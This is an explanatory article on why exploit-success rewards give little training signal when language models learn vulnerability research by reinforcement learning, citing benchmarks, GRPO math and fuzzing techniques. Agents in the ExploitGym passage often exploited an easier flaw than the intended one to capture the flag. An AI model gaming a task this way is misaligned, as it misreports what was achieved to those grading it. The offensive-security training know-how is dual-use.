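# Sparse rewards in vulnerability research: why exploit success gives a learning agent little feedback

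## Vulnerability research as a learning problem

Vulnerability research involves searching for software flaws that an attacker could use and showing what each flaw allows. Researchers have begun to train language models to do this by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and an automatic score determines which of its behaviours become more likely. The method depends on that score, which gives little feedback in this field. An agent may take hundreds of steps against a well-defended program and then receive a single number, which is nearly always zero.

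A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone break a security rule the program should enforce, for instance by making it read memory that should be off limits. A proof of concept (PoC) is an input that triggers the vulnerability, proving it is real. The visible effect is usually a crash, in which the program stops on its own or is stopped by a sanitizer, which is instrumentation that detects and reports illegal memory accesses and similar errors. A crash proves that a fault exists, but as Brumley (2026) points out in *Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities*, it does not establish control over the target or access to its data. To gain that control or access, a researcher builds exploit primitives, which are limited, repeatable capabilities such as reading the program's memory. An exploit combines primitives until the attacker can do something that matters, most often run code of their choosing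 inside the target.

Much teaching and testing in the field uses capture-the-flag tasks. The organiser hides a string, the flag, where only someone who has broken the program can read it, and anyone who produces the string passes. Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, did the same to train a small model to gain root (full administrator rights) on Linux machines. For each run, they put a new random string in a file that only root can open.

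### One search, from source code to control

Suppose an agent receives a program's source code and a short description of a known flaw in it. The agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and runs its loop of actions and observations. The agent reads the code and guesses where the flaw is and what kind of input would reach it. It then writes a candidate input, runs the program on it and looks at the result. Most candidates have no visible effect because the program rejects them long before they reach the flaw. After some revision, one candidate reaches the faulty code, and a later one crashes the program.

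The crash may still come from a fault other than the one the task named. *Mastermind* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes success on CyberGym, a large benchmark of real vulnerabilities, as a PoC that crashes the vulnerable build but not the patched one. Where the task asks for an exploit, the agent must also turn the fault into a first primitive, usually build others from it, and finally take control. A program called a verifier then decides whether the attempt succeeded.

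| Step | What it establishes | What comes back to the agent | Score, if only a full exploit counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the code and the description | A guess about the flaw | Source text | None |
| Run candidate inputs | Whether the program accepts them | Program output, error messages | None |
| Reach the faulty code | The input exercises the right place | Debugger or coverage output | None |
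| Cause a crash | A fault occurs on this input | Crash or sanitizer report | None |
| Build a primitive | A limited, repeatable power | Memory contents, debugger output | None |
| Take control and submit | The attacker decides what the program does | The verdict | 1 or 0 |

*EXPLOITBENCH* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) builds this division into its tools. The benchmark gives agents known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine inside the Chrome browser, and six tools. Five of these fetch the task, run shell commands and handle files, so the agent can rebuild the target or attach a debugger any number of times. Only the sixth returns a score. It runs the submission against clean copies of the program that the agent cannot alter, and reports which stages the submission demonstrated, without diagnostic information.

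### How the score changes the model

In reinforcement learning terms, the model is the policy. Given everything the agent has seen so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next action. An action is what the model produces, such as a shell command, and an observation is what comes back. Observations are partial because the agent never sees the program's whole internal state. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, compares this to walking through a maze while seeing only what is directly ahead. A rollout is one complete attempt, from first action to final score. The reward is that score, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected reward.

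Most current training of language models does this with a policy gradient. Write θ for the model's weights, *a*ₜ for the action at step *t*, *s*ₜ for what the agent has seen by then, and *R* for the reward of the whole rollout. The direction in which to move the weights is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

where *J* is the expected reward and π is the probability that the policy gives to an action. The gradient on the right is the change of weights that would make action *a*ₜ more likely. *R* sets how hard to push. Nobody can compute the average over all possible rollouts, so the trainer samples some, scores them and averages over those.

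The target program does not appear in the formula. The probability of a rollout is the product of the model's probability of taking each action and the environment's probability of responding as it did. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models, works through the derivative and shows that the environment's factors drop out because they do not depend on the weights. The reward therefore need not be differentiable, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes; any rule that yields a number will do. This makes it possible to train a model on exploit development, since nobody could take a derivative through a browser engine and a debugger. But *R* is the update's only measure of how good the rollout was, so a rollout with an *R* of zero contributes nothing to the sum, however close it came to succeeding.

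These updates are noisy because each rests on a small set of rollouts. According to the same textbook, the noise is worse when scores are mostly 0 or 1 than when they cluster. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline, such as the average score, from each rollout's score, which reduces the variance of the update without changing its expected value. The difference between a rollout's score and the baseline is called the advantage.

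Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, gets its baseline cheaply. An older and widely used algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second model of about the same size as the first to predict it. GRPO instead runs the same task several times and compares the rollouts with one another. For rollout *i* in a group with scores *R*₁ to *R*_G, the advantage is

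$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Suppose a model produces eight rollouts, each with a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. If four succeed, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each success gets an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. If only one succeeds, the mean falls to 0.125 and the standard deviation to about 0.33, so the success gets about +2.65 and each failure about −0.38. The formula thus gives a success a larger advantage when successes are rarer. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the rewards contribute nothing to the weight update.

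Every token (a word or part of one) in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. In a successful attempt, the dead ends get the same +2.65 as the step that made it succeed. Normann and colleagues leave out the division by the standard deviation. With rewards of 0 and 1, a lone success in eight would then get an advantage of 0.875, compared with 0.5 for a success in an evenly split group, a much smaller difference than with the division. GRPO also limits how far a single update can move the model, but this matters less here.

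### Four properties of the reward

Researchers usually call the reward in such tasks sparse, but they don't all mean the same thing. *Harnessing Uncertainty* (2025), which concerns agents on long tasks, calls the reward sparse because it is zero at every step except the last. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) links sparsity to rewards that are typically binary and apply only to a whole sequence. A workable definition covers a reward that is zero on almost every rollout or arrives only at the end of a long one. These two properties can occur separately, and two others are often conflated with them.

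A reward is binary if it has two possible values. It is rare if almost every rollout of the current model earns nothing. The usual measure of this is the success rate *p*, the probability that one rollout solves the task. A reward is delayed if it comes only after many actions. It is uninformative about the cause of failure if rollouts that failed for different reasons receive the same reward.

None of these implies the others. Root access in the experiments of Normann and colleagues is binary and comes at the end, but it was never rare, since their small model reached root in 40.8% of test runs before any training. A reward with many grades can still be rare if the agent never reaches the lowest one. *Antares* (2026) trains a system to locate vulnerable code in a repository and computes several reward components from the finished rollout, so the reward is delayed but not simply pass or fail.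 A password prompt gives immediate feedback, but that feedback is binary, nearly always negative, and does not show how the guess was wrong.

Rarity, unlike the other three, depends on both the task and the model. The value of *p* can rise from almost zero to almost one without any change to the verifier.

These properties also cause different problems. A rare reward causes an exploration problem, because the model has to stumble on a success before there is anything to reinforce. A delayed and uninformative reward causes a credit-assignment problem, because it is hard to tell which actions in a rollout caused the outcome. *Harnessing Uncertainty* identifies both as the basic difficulties of long tasks with a single final reward, and a fix for one may not help with the other. Delay is harmful because many actions share one reward. It generally does not shrink the reward in language model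 training, although classical reinforcement learning often gives later rewards less weight. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, gives the example of an agent that makes one wrong tool call on its third turn and then acts correctly dozens of times. With one score for the whole rollout, the correct actions receive the same penalty as the mistake.

Exploit success often has all four properties at once. The verifier returns only yes or no. Against hard targets the answer is nearly always no. In the main test that Lee and Brumley published in May 2026, none of eight publicly deployed models managed to run its own code on any of 41 V8 flaws, though an unreleased model did so on 18. The answer may come only after a long search, up to 300 turns in that benchmark. An agent also gets the same zero whether it never found the faulty code, crashed the program and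 got stuck, or built working primitives but failed at the last step. With an easier target or a stronger model, success is no longer rare, and the other three properties then do much less harm.

### What the agent reads and what trains it

An agent working on a vulnerability gets plenty of feedback. Compilers print errors, the debugger shows where the program stopped, and a sanitizer report lists the functions that led to an illegal access. These observations enter the model's context, the running text from which it chooses its next action, and a capable model uses them well. But they do not change the model's weights, so the agent loses whatever it worked out about the program when the rollout ends and the next one starts from a clean context.

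The trainer uses the reward after the rollout to compute the advantage and update the weights, and the reward does not need to be part of the model's input. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* describes this separation in general terms. Observations update an agent's internal state at each step, while the learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters on a slower time scale. In the training of *Antares*, the output of each terminal command, cut to 2,000 characters, goes into the rollout as input for the model. A separate program computes the reward from the whole rollout.

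A rollout can therefore contain many observations but no reward. An agent may spend hundreds of turns reading debugger output and correcting its mistakes, then stop one step short of controlling the target program. If the other rollouts on the task also score zero, training treats that attempt the same as one in which the agent listed a directory and gave up. Observations shape learning only when some rollouts in the group succeed, because the update then reinforces how the model responded to what it read.

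Whether information is an observation or part of the reward depends on how it is used, not on where it comes from. A crash report is an observation when the agent reads it and part of the reward when a trainer writes a rule to score it. Lee and Brumley's grading tool serves both purposes, because the agent can also call it during the rollout, as often as it wants, and read the result before continuing.

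### The contrast with mathematics and ordinary code

Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks had its first big successes with language models in mathematics, where conditions are much more favorable than in vulnerability research. *DeepSeekMath* trained its model on about 144,000 questions, with 64 sampled answers to each. Before this stage, the model already solved 82.9% of the school-level word problems in GSM8K and 46.8% of the harder problems in MATH. If the training questions were about as difficult as the MATH test, an average group held about 30 correct answers and 34 wrong ones, which gave the algorithm plenty of both to compare. (That project scored answers with a learned reward model, while many later ones only check whether the final answer is right.) The answers were also short, at most 1,024 tokens. After training, the model solved 88.2% of the GSM8K problems and 51.7% of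 the MATH problems.

Answers have grown longer since then. According to Zhang, they typically range from 500 tokens for easy problems to more than 30,000 for competition mathematics. Rollouts are longer still for agents that act in an environment, with 10 to over 100 turns and routinely more than 100,000 tokens. In one reported setup for repairing software, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. For vulnerability reproduction, Du and colleagues report that a single rollout can take minutes and use millions of tokens, so finding even one success takes a lot of time and computation.

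Ordinary programming tasks fall between the two. They commonly come with unit tests, each of which checks one behaviour, so a program that passes seven of ten tests is visibly better than one that passes two. An exploit does not divide naturally into such parts. Normann and colleagues considered rewarding intermediate progress but decided against it because they had no reliable way to verify progress across different kinds of weakness. The same difficulty arises in mathematics, and they note that the developers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, reported it too.

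A shortage of tasks is probably not the main obstacle. Brumley, who is also chief AI and science officer of the security company Bugcrowd, says he has supplied some companies with up to 10,000 training environments a month. That is a supplier's own figure, but the supply is large even if he overstates it. However, the model being trained may never solve some of these environments, and Normann and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning can reinforce only rollouts that occasionally succeed. They first had their model imitate recorded solutions, a step called supervised fine-tuning, so that it would solve a fair share of the tasks before reinforcement learning began.

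Hard mathematics has the same problem. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* describes how a model that assigns the right answer a probability near zero may never produce it, and so may never receive any signal to learn from. But a large collection of mathematics questions also includes thousands that the model sometimes gets right, and training continues on those. In a collection of exploit tasks against hardened software, nearly all may be ones the model never solves.

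## How little a rare pass or fail teaches

Information theory puts a number on how much a pass-or-fail verdict can teach. It measures surprise. An outcome that had probability *q* carries −log₂ *q* bits, so a foregone conclusion carries nothing and the result of a fair coin toss carries one bit. If a rollout succeeds with probability *p*, a success carries −log₂ *p* bits and a failure −log₂(1 − *p*). Weighting each outcome by how often it happens gives the average for one rollout:

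$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This average reaches its maximum of 1 bit at *p* = 0.5, where the verdict is hardest to predict. It falls to 0.081 bits at *p* = 0.01 and to 0.011 bits at *p* = 0.001. A model that fails 999 times in 1,000 therefore needs about 88 rollouts to get as much information as it would from one rollout on a task it solves half the time.

Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), written for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares reinforcement learning with pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Ord estimates that each token provides at most 16 bits of information early in pretraining and about 3 bits by the end. Reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail score provides at most one bit for a whole rollout, and rollouts of more than 10,000 tokens were already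 common in 2025. For agents that produce a million tokens per task, that is at most a millionth of a bit per token. Ord concludes that the shift to reinforcement learning cut the information available per hour of training by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000.

When success is rare, a verdict teaches far less than the one-bit maximum, as Dwarkesh Patel pointed out in a 2025 essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast. A model that sees the right answer, as in pretraining, can learn −log₂ *p* bits from it, and the worse the model is, the more it can learn. At *p* = 0.01, that is 6.6 bits from every example. A model learning from verdicts gets those 6.6 bits only when it succeeds, once in a hundred tries. Patel also argues from scaling laws that each tenfold improvement in *p* takes roughly the same amount of computation. If so, going from one success in 100,000 to one in 10,000 takes about as much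 computation as going from one in 100 to one in 10, and a model that starts out weak spends most of its training where verdicts carry almost no information.

### What counting bits leaves out

The average is low, but a success carries far more information than a failure. Out of 100 rollouts at *p* = 0.01, the 99 expected failures carry about 1.4 bits in total, while the one expected success carries 6.6, roughly enough to identify one item out of a hundred. The trainer also has the full record of the successful attempt and can reinforce every step of it. In a June 2026 follow-up for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel describes reinforcement learning as a way of producing data, in which the trainer spends computation against a verifier until good rollouts turn up, then trains the model to predict them. On this view, a rare success is valuable, but finding it takes a lot of computation.

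As Ord himself notes, the number of bits in a reward only sets an upper limit on what a model can learn from it. The model may learn less, and some bits are far more useful than others. Knowing whether an attempt worked matters more than knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog essay that labels itself speculative, notes that reinforcement learning often works much faster than the bit count would suggest. It often takes a language model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred or a few thousand training steps, and strong gains can appear in ten. The essay attributes this to the few bits all concerning the task, while most of what a model learns from predicting text is unrelated to it. It also points out that imitating a model's own successful rollouts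 gives a training target at every token but still works less well than policy gradients.

That is a plausible account of why reinforcement learning works where it does, but the essay includes no experiment to test it. The account doesn't help with the hardest targets, because it keeps Patel's condition that a model must first reach a non-trivial success rate by other means.

Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2024), in *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, measure how much the agent's current policy improves after an update on a given reward, which is closer to what a trainer cares about. They tested this measure only on two small navigation tasks, but it is useful here because it depends on the learner. The same exploit verdict can be very informative for a model that sometimes succeeds and useless for one whose rollouts all fail.

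Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning scales poorly in practice. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates from OpenAI's published benchmark results that reinforcement learning typically takes 10,000 times more training computation to match the gain from 100 times more computation when the model is run. Low information per rollout can't be the whole reason, because a constant inefficiency would multiply the computation needed for every gain by the same factor and would not make returns diminish faster.

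### Groups that all fail or all succeed

When all the rollouts in a GRPO group fail, or all succeed, every rollout gets an advantage of zero, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model* (2026) proves. With binary rewards, only groups with at least one success and one failure provide a training signal for the task. Other terms in the training objective, such as a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, may still change the weights, but they don't train the model to solve the task.

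A group of *G* rollouts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^G and all succeed with probability *p*^G, so the chance of a mixed group is

$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

For groups of eight, this gives:

| Success rate *p* | Average information per rollout | Information in one success | Chance of a mixed group | Groups needed per mixed group, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 99% | 1 |
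| 0.1 | 0.47 bits | 3.3 bits | 57% | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.081 bits | 6.6 bits | 7.7% | 13 |
| 0.001 | 0.011 bits | 10 bits | 0.8% | 125 |

Larger groups help, but a group needs 69 rollouts to have an even chance of containing both a pass and a fail when *p* = 0.01, and 693 when *p* = 0.001.

Many rollouts are wasted even on tasks that are not especially hard. In *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two mid-sized models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family to repair software. Each batch had 64 tasks with a group of eight rollouts per task, and they discarded a group if all eight received the same reward. In their baseline runs, about 26 of the 64 groups remained for the smaller model and about 31 for the larger one, so more than half contributed nothing to an update.

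An average success rate can overstate how often an agent gets useful feedback, because tasks differ in difficulty. In Du and colleagues' CyberGym results, GPT-5.4 mini reproduced 22% of 200 vulnerabilities on its first attempt. If each vulnerability had a 22% success rate, at least one of eight independent attempts should have succeeded on 86% of them. The actual figure was 42.5%. All eight attempts failed on the other 57.5%, and a GRPO group made of those attempts would have been useless for training. The gap was smaller for the stronger GPT-5.5, with 88% expected from its first-attempt rate and 63% observed. Successes were concentrated on some tasks, which probably explains why Du and colleagues call the benchmark's pass-or-fail criterion "too sparse for GRPO" despite the 22% average, and why they trained on partial credit instead.

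*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a strong negative correlation across training checkpoints between performance and the share of problems on which every rollout fails (*r* = −0.86). This is weak evidence that such failures hold training back, since a worse model will fail more often whatever made it worse.

### Noise from lone successes and long rollouts

Mixed groups also differ in how useful they are. One way to compare them is to count the pairs of one success and one failure in each. A group of eight rollouts has 16 such pairs if it is evenly split and 7 if only one rollout succeeds. Zhu and colleagues found that many of the groups left after their filter were lopsided.

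The size of the update depends on how the algorithm normalizes rewards. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that if the trainer only subtracts the mean, the update shrinks towards zero as successes become very rare or very common. Dividing by the standard deviation restores the update's size but concentrates it on the rare outcome. Advantages in a group sum to zero, so a lone success in a group of eight carries as much weight as the seven failures together. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) identifies this disproportionate weight on one rollout as a problem. Most rollouts fail, so most terms in the update are negative. *HPO* (2026) treats that imbalance as a source of instability and gives the negative terms less weight.

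Longer attempts succeed less often. Suppose an exploit takes twenty decisions and the agent gets each one right 80% of the time. If the decisions are independent and a single mistake is fatal, the agent succeeds with probability 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%. At 90% per decision, it would succeed about 12% of the time. At 80%, a typical failed attempt still gets about sixteen of the twenty decisions right, but the update penalizes all twenty.

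An agent with a debugger can notice a bad guess and try again, so assuming that no mistake can be undone is too pessimistic. With one retry at every decision, the chance of getting each one right rises to 96%, and the whole attempt succeeds 44% of the time. But retries help only when the agent can see its mistake, and in exploit development some mistakes show up many steps later or not at all.

The same toy model shows why learning from the final score is slow. Suppose training raises the success rate on one of the twenty decisions from 80% to 100%. The overall success rate then rises only from 1.15% to 1.44%. Telling those two rates apart with reasonable confidence would take roughly 12,000 rollouts of each version.

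Rarity and length both add variance to the gradient. A reward of 0 or 1 has mean *p* and standard deviation √(*p*(1 − *p*)). The standard deviation equals the mean at *p* = 0.5, but it is about ten times the mean at *p* = 0.01 and about 32 times at *p* = 0.001. Patel says that in practice a model learns almost nothing from a batch with no correct answer, but when a batch has one, "you get this giant spike".

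Length adds noise because most of the tokens that share a rollout's advantage had no bearing on the outcome. Their contributions average out to zero over very many rollouts, but they don't cancel within a single batch. If the contributions are uncorrelated and similar in size, their variance grows in proportion to the number of tokens, while the useful signal from the few decisive steps stays the same. A rollout ten times as long then needs about ten times as many repetitions for an equally clean update. Some versions of GRPO divide by the length of the rollout, which keeps long attempts from dominating. *HPO* notes that this also gives long wrong answers a smaller penalty per token than short ones.

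### The price of one success

Du and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 averaged 407.6 seconds and about 211,000 net tokens per rollout across 517 valid rollouts on CyberGym. At a success rate of *p* = 0.01, one success takes 100 rollouts on average, or about 11 hours and 21 million tokens if the rollouts run one after another. At *p* = 0.001, it takes nearly five days and 211 million tokens.

These figures are only an illustration. The time and tokens per rollout come from a benchmark where GPT-5.5 succeeds on almost a quarter of its first attempts, but the success rate used here is much lower and was picked for round numbers. Attempts on harder targets tend to run longer, though a trainer can run many rollouts in parallel, which saves time but not tokens. A trainer may also need many more rollouts than the average. At *p* = 0.01, 100 rollouts have a 37% chance of producing no success, and a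 95% chance of at least one success takes about 300 rollouts, or 34 hours in series.

### Success rates on real targets

How low *p* is in practice depends on the agent and the target. The broadest evidence comes from *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 898 real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw, an input that triggers it and a running target, so it does not have to find the flaw itself. It has two hours to write an exploit that runs code the target should not allow. To prove success, the agent must retrieve a freshly generated flag that it can reach only by running such code.

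An attempt counts as a success only if the agent captures the flag by exploiting the intended flaw. A second AI agent reads the record of the attempt and rejects it if the exploit used a different flaw. Wang and colleagues tested two models in this role against expert labels on 58 attempts; one agreed with the experts on all 58 and the other on 56. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags but had only 120 successes, and Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 but had 157. Often the agent had found an easier flaw near the intended one and switched to it.

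The main runs had standard defences turned off, such as the random placement of code and data in memory. Wang and colleagues then turned the defences on and reran the tasks each model had solved.

| Model | Successes out of 898 | Ordinary programs (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | Still successful with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 107 | 38 | 12 | 45 |
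| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos Preview succeeded on 17.5% of the instances and GLM-5.1 on 0.4%. If these were the models' average success rates over repeated attempts, at most 79% of groups of eight attempts would contain both passes and fails for Mythos Preview, and at most 3.5% would for GLM-5.1. Differences between tasks would lower both figures. The same verifier on the same tasks would give Mythos Preview a usable reward and GLM-5.1 almost none. Turning on defences has a similar effect on a single model, reducing Claude Opus 4.6's successes from 15 to none.

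The three strongest models solved about the same share of V8 instances as of ordinary programs, though Wang and colleagues describe V8 as substantially harder. The models solved fewer V8 instances in total, but there were far fewer to solve. The kernel is more clearly harder, since only Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved more than one kernel instance. One reason Wang and colleagues give is that a crashed kernel leaves the agent very little to learn from.

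A low score doesn't always mean that a model lacks the skill. Claude Opus 4.7 did worse than the older Opus 4.6, and in its records it often judged a flaw unexploitable and stopped early, after 14 minutes on average compared with 67 for Opus 4.6. More time also helps some models. With six hours per instance instead of two, Mythos Preview reached 204 successes and was still improving, while Opus 4.6 levelled off within the first half hour and ended with 16. Attempts also take much more time and money here than on CyberGym. GPT-5.5 averaged 70 minutes and an estimated $35 per instance, so at *p* = 0.01 one success would take about 116 hours in series and $3,500.

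Newer models score higher. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported ExploitGym success rates of 42.4% for the model of that name, 30.3% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 22.0% for Claude Opus 5. These are OpenAI's own figures, each the best result at any effort setting, so they are only loosely comparable with the May results, but the upward trend is clear enough. The best models are approaching a 50% success rate on such tasks, the rate at which a pass or fail carries the most information.

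Success rates also fall on newer vulnerabilities. On EXPLOITBENCH, the V8 benchmark on which no public model had run its own code in the main test in May, OpenAI reports scores of 100% for Astra and 78.5% for Sol. OpenAI was concerned that the models might have encountered these older flaws before, so it built a second version from vulnerabilities dating from June to August 2026. On that version, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. The drop may partly reflect less familiarity and partly harder flaws, but either way, a reward that Sol would earn on most attempts at the older set becomes rare on the newer one.

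*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security, reports how the same two models performed on real software and hardware with no planted flaws, where the agent may have to find the vulnerability itself. Success rose from 14% for Sol to 63% for Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any elite challenges, the top category. Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, so difficulty ratings are only a rough guide to where a given model's rewards will be sparse.

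Exploits already succeed often in other parts of the field. On EVMbench, a test built on flaws in smart contracts (programs that hold and move money on a blockchain), the best model exploited 72% of the flaws, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities on their own* (2026). Telling the agents where to look raised exploit success from 63% to 96%, so *p* also depends on how much information the task provides.

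At the other extreme, some tasks have a success rate of zero for every model. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of their 898 flaws may not be exploitable at all, and they don't have a known exploit for every one. Across all their runs, including the longer ones, the agents solved 239. For the remaining 659, a trainer who keeps running rollouts can't tell from the reward whether the exploit is beyond today's models or doesn't exist.

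## Why near misses look like failures, and what code coverage adds

A failed exploit attempt rarely shows how close it came, partly because the verifier returns only pass or fail and partly because of how software works. At each branch, a program tests a condition and continues in one of two directions, depending on whether the condition is true or false. An input that narrowly fails the test therefore goes the same way as one that fails it by a wide margin.

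Suppose a program reads four bytes from a file and continues only if they equal a particular 32-bit number. Four bytes can hold 2³² different values, so random guessing takes about 4.3 billion tries on average, or about 50 days at 1,000 tries per second. A guess with three of the four bytes right fails in the same way as a guess with none right, so a failure only rules out that one value.

Now suppose the program gave a signal whenever the next byte was right, starting from the first. A random search would find the first byte after 256 tries on average, keep it, and move on to the second. Finding all four bytes would take about 1,024 tries, or roughly a second. The speedup comes entirely from the feedback. A real search also has to discover which bytes matter. If each try changes one random byte of a 1,000-byte file, the search takes about a million tries, which is still only 17 minutes.

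*NEUZZ* (She, Pei and colleagues, 2018) describes the problem as a function that equals 1 if an input triggers a bug and 0 otherwise. Across all possible inputs, this function is flat almost everywhere, with a few very sharp jumps, so a method that improves its guesses by following a slope has none to follow there. Reinforcement learning has the same problem, because all rollouts on a flat stretch score the same.

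A language model that can read the source code can find the 32-bit number there and copy it into the file instead of guessing. The task is harder when an input must satisfy many conditions at once and some depend on calculations spread over several files. If the model gets one condition wrong, the program may exit without an error, and the model has to work out which condition failed. Symbolic execution, an older technique, treats the conditions along a path through the program as equations and solves them. It works well on small programs, but the number of paths grows very quickly with the number of branches.

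### Coverage-guided fuzzing

Fuzzing means testing a program with large numbers of automatically generated inputs. Its developers had to deal with flat feedback long before anyone trained language models to find vulnerabilities, and their most popular solution is to record which parts of the program each input runs. Nicolae, Eisele and Zeller (2023), in *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing*, describe a loop that goes roughly like this:

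1. Start with a small collection of sample inputs, called seeds.
2. Pick one and mutate it, for example by flipping bits or inserting and deleting bytes.
3. Run the program on the result, with instrumentation that records which code ran.
4. If the input reached code that no earlier input had reached, add it to the collection. Otherwise discard it.
5. Save any input that makes the program crash or hang, then return to step 2.

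Coverage feedback lets a fuzzer build on partial progress. Suppose a flaw lies behind five checks in a row, and one mutation in 256 passes any given check. Passing all five at once would take about 1.1 trillion tries on average. With coverage feedback, the fuzzer keeps the first input that passes the first check, mutates it to pass the second, and continues this way through the rest. If it always mutates the input that has passed the most checks, it needs about 1,280 tries on average. Some reinforcement learning methods similarly give an agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states.

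Coverage is easier to increase than the number of bugs found because, as She and colleagues point out, far more inputs reach new code than trigger a vulnerability. Fuzzers differ in what they count as new. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, explain that AFL, one of the most widely used fuzzers, keeps an input if it takes a new branch, or a known branch sufficiently more often than before. LibFuzzer likewise counts each combination of a branch and how often the input takes it. Counting repetitions helps find flaws that appear only after a loop has run many times.

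The method has found many bugs. According to Böhme and Falk, Google had run fuzzers on more than 25,000 machines since December 2016 and found about 16,000 bugs in Chrome and 11,000 in over 160 open-source projects.

### Splitting comparisons and measuring distance

Branch coverage alone doesn't help with the 32-bit comparison, which is a single branch. An input with three correct bytes reaches no new code, so the fuzzer discards it. Comparison splitting provides the byte-by-byte feedback of the example by changing the program before fuzzing starts. A compiler rewrites the comparison as four one-byte tests, each of which runs only if the previous one succeeded. The program accepts the same inputs as before, but each correct byte now leads to new code, so the fuzzer keeps the input that contained it.

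A fuzzer can also record how closely the two sides of each comparison match without changing the program's logic, and LibFuzzer has an option for this. Either way, the fuzzer has more to record and a larger collection of inputs to work through, many of them saved for progress that turns out not to help.

Neither technique helps when a close match doesn't mean the input is close to a solution. If a program computes a cryptographic hash of its input and compares it with a stored value, changing one bit of the input changes about half the bits of the hash, so an input whose hash nearly matches is no more likely to be close to the correct input than any other.

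Directed fuzzing is used when the tester already knows which code to reach, as in the CyberGym tasks, where the agent receives a description of a known flaw. The fuzzer maps which functions call which others and where their branches lead. It then estimates how many steps separate each piece of code from the target, and mutates the inputs that came closest more often. An input that stops two steps short therefore scores better than one that stops twenty steps short.

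But the number of steps is a poor measure of difficulty. An input one branch away from the target may still have to pass a 32-bit comparison, while an input ten branches away may have only easy checks left. The map can also include routes that no input could ever take. A simpler version of the same idea marks a branch as nearly covered when an input has reached a neighbouring one. MTFuzz, one of several fuzzers that use a neural network to imitate the program under test, does this, according to Nicolae and colleagues.

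### Neural approximations of a program

NEUZZ, built by She and colleagues, was the first in that family. It trains a neural network to predict, from the bytes of an input, which connections between pieces of code the program will follow. The initial training data comes from an ordinary fuzzer. The network is smooth, so a computer can calculate how a small change to each byte would alter the prediction, even where that change would not alter the program's behavior. NEUZZ picks a target connection, mutates the bytes with the largest effect on its prediction, runs the real program on the resulting inputs and later retrains the network on what happened.

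Dongdong She and colleagues illustrate this with a program that computes 3 to the power *a* + *b* and runs faulty code only if the result lies between 1 and 2. That happens when *a* + *b* is between 0 and about 0.63, a narrow range to hit by random mutation. If a fuzzer has already found inputs that reach the program's other two branches, a neural network trained on those inputs fits a smooth surface over them. The slope of that surface shows which way to change *a* and *b* to reach the faulty code.

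In 24-hour tests on ten real programs reported by She and colleagues, NEUZZ reached three times as much new code as any of the ten other fuzzers. It also found 31 previously unknown bugs that the others missed.

Five years later, Nicolae and colleagues tested NEUZZ and a successor against standard fuzzers on 23 programs, using more than 11 years of processor time. They concluded that the original performance claims "do not hold". They also built Neuzz++, which did better than NEUZZ, but standard fuzzers still beat it in almost every case.

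Some fuzzers use a neural network as a smooth approximation of the program being tested. The approximation is least accurate at branches, where the program's behaviour changes abruptly, and those are the places a fuzzer most needs to get past. Most of these fuzzers also built their training data from a list of the code that some input had already reached, so the network could not aim for unreached code and found it only by luck. A language model is in much the same position when every rollout in a group fails, because it has no successful attempt to learn from.

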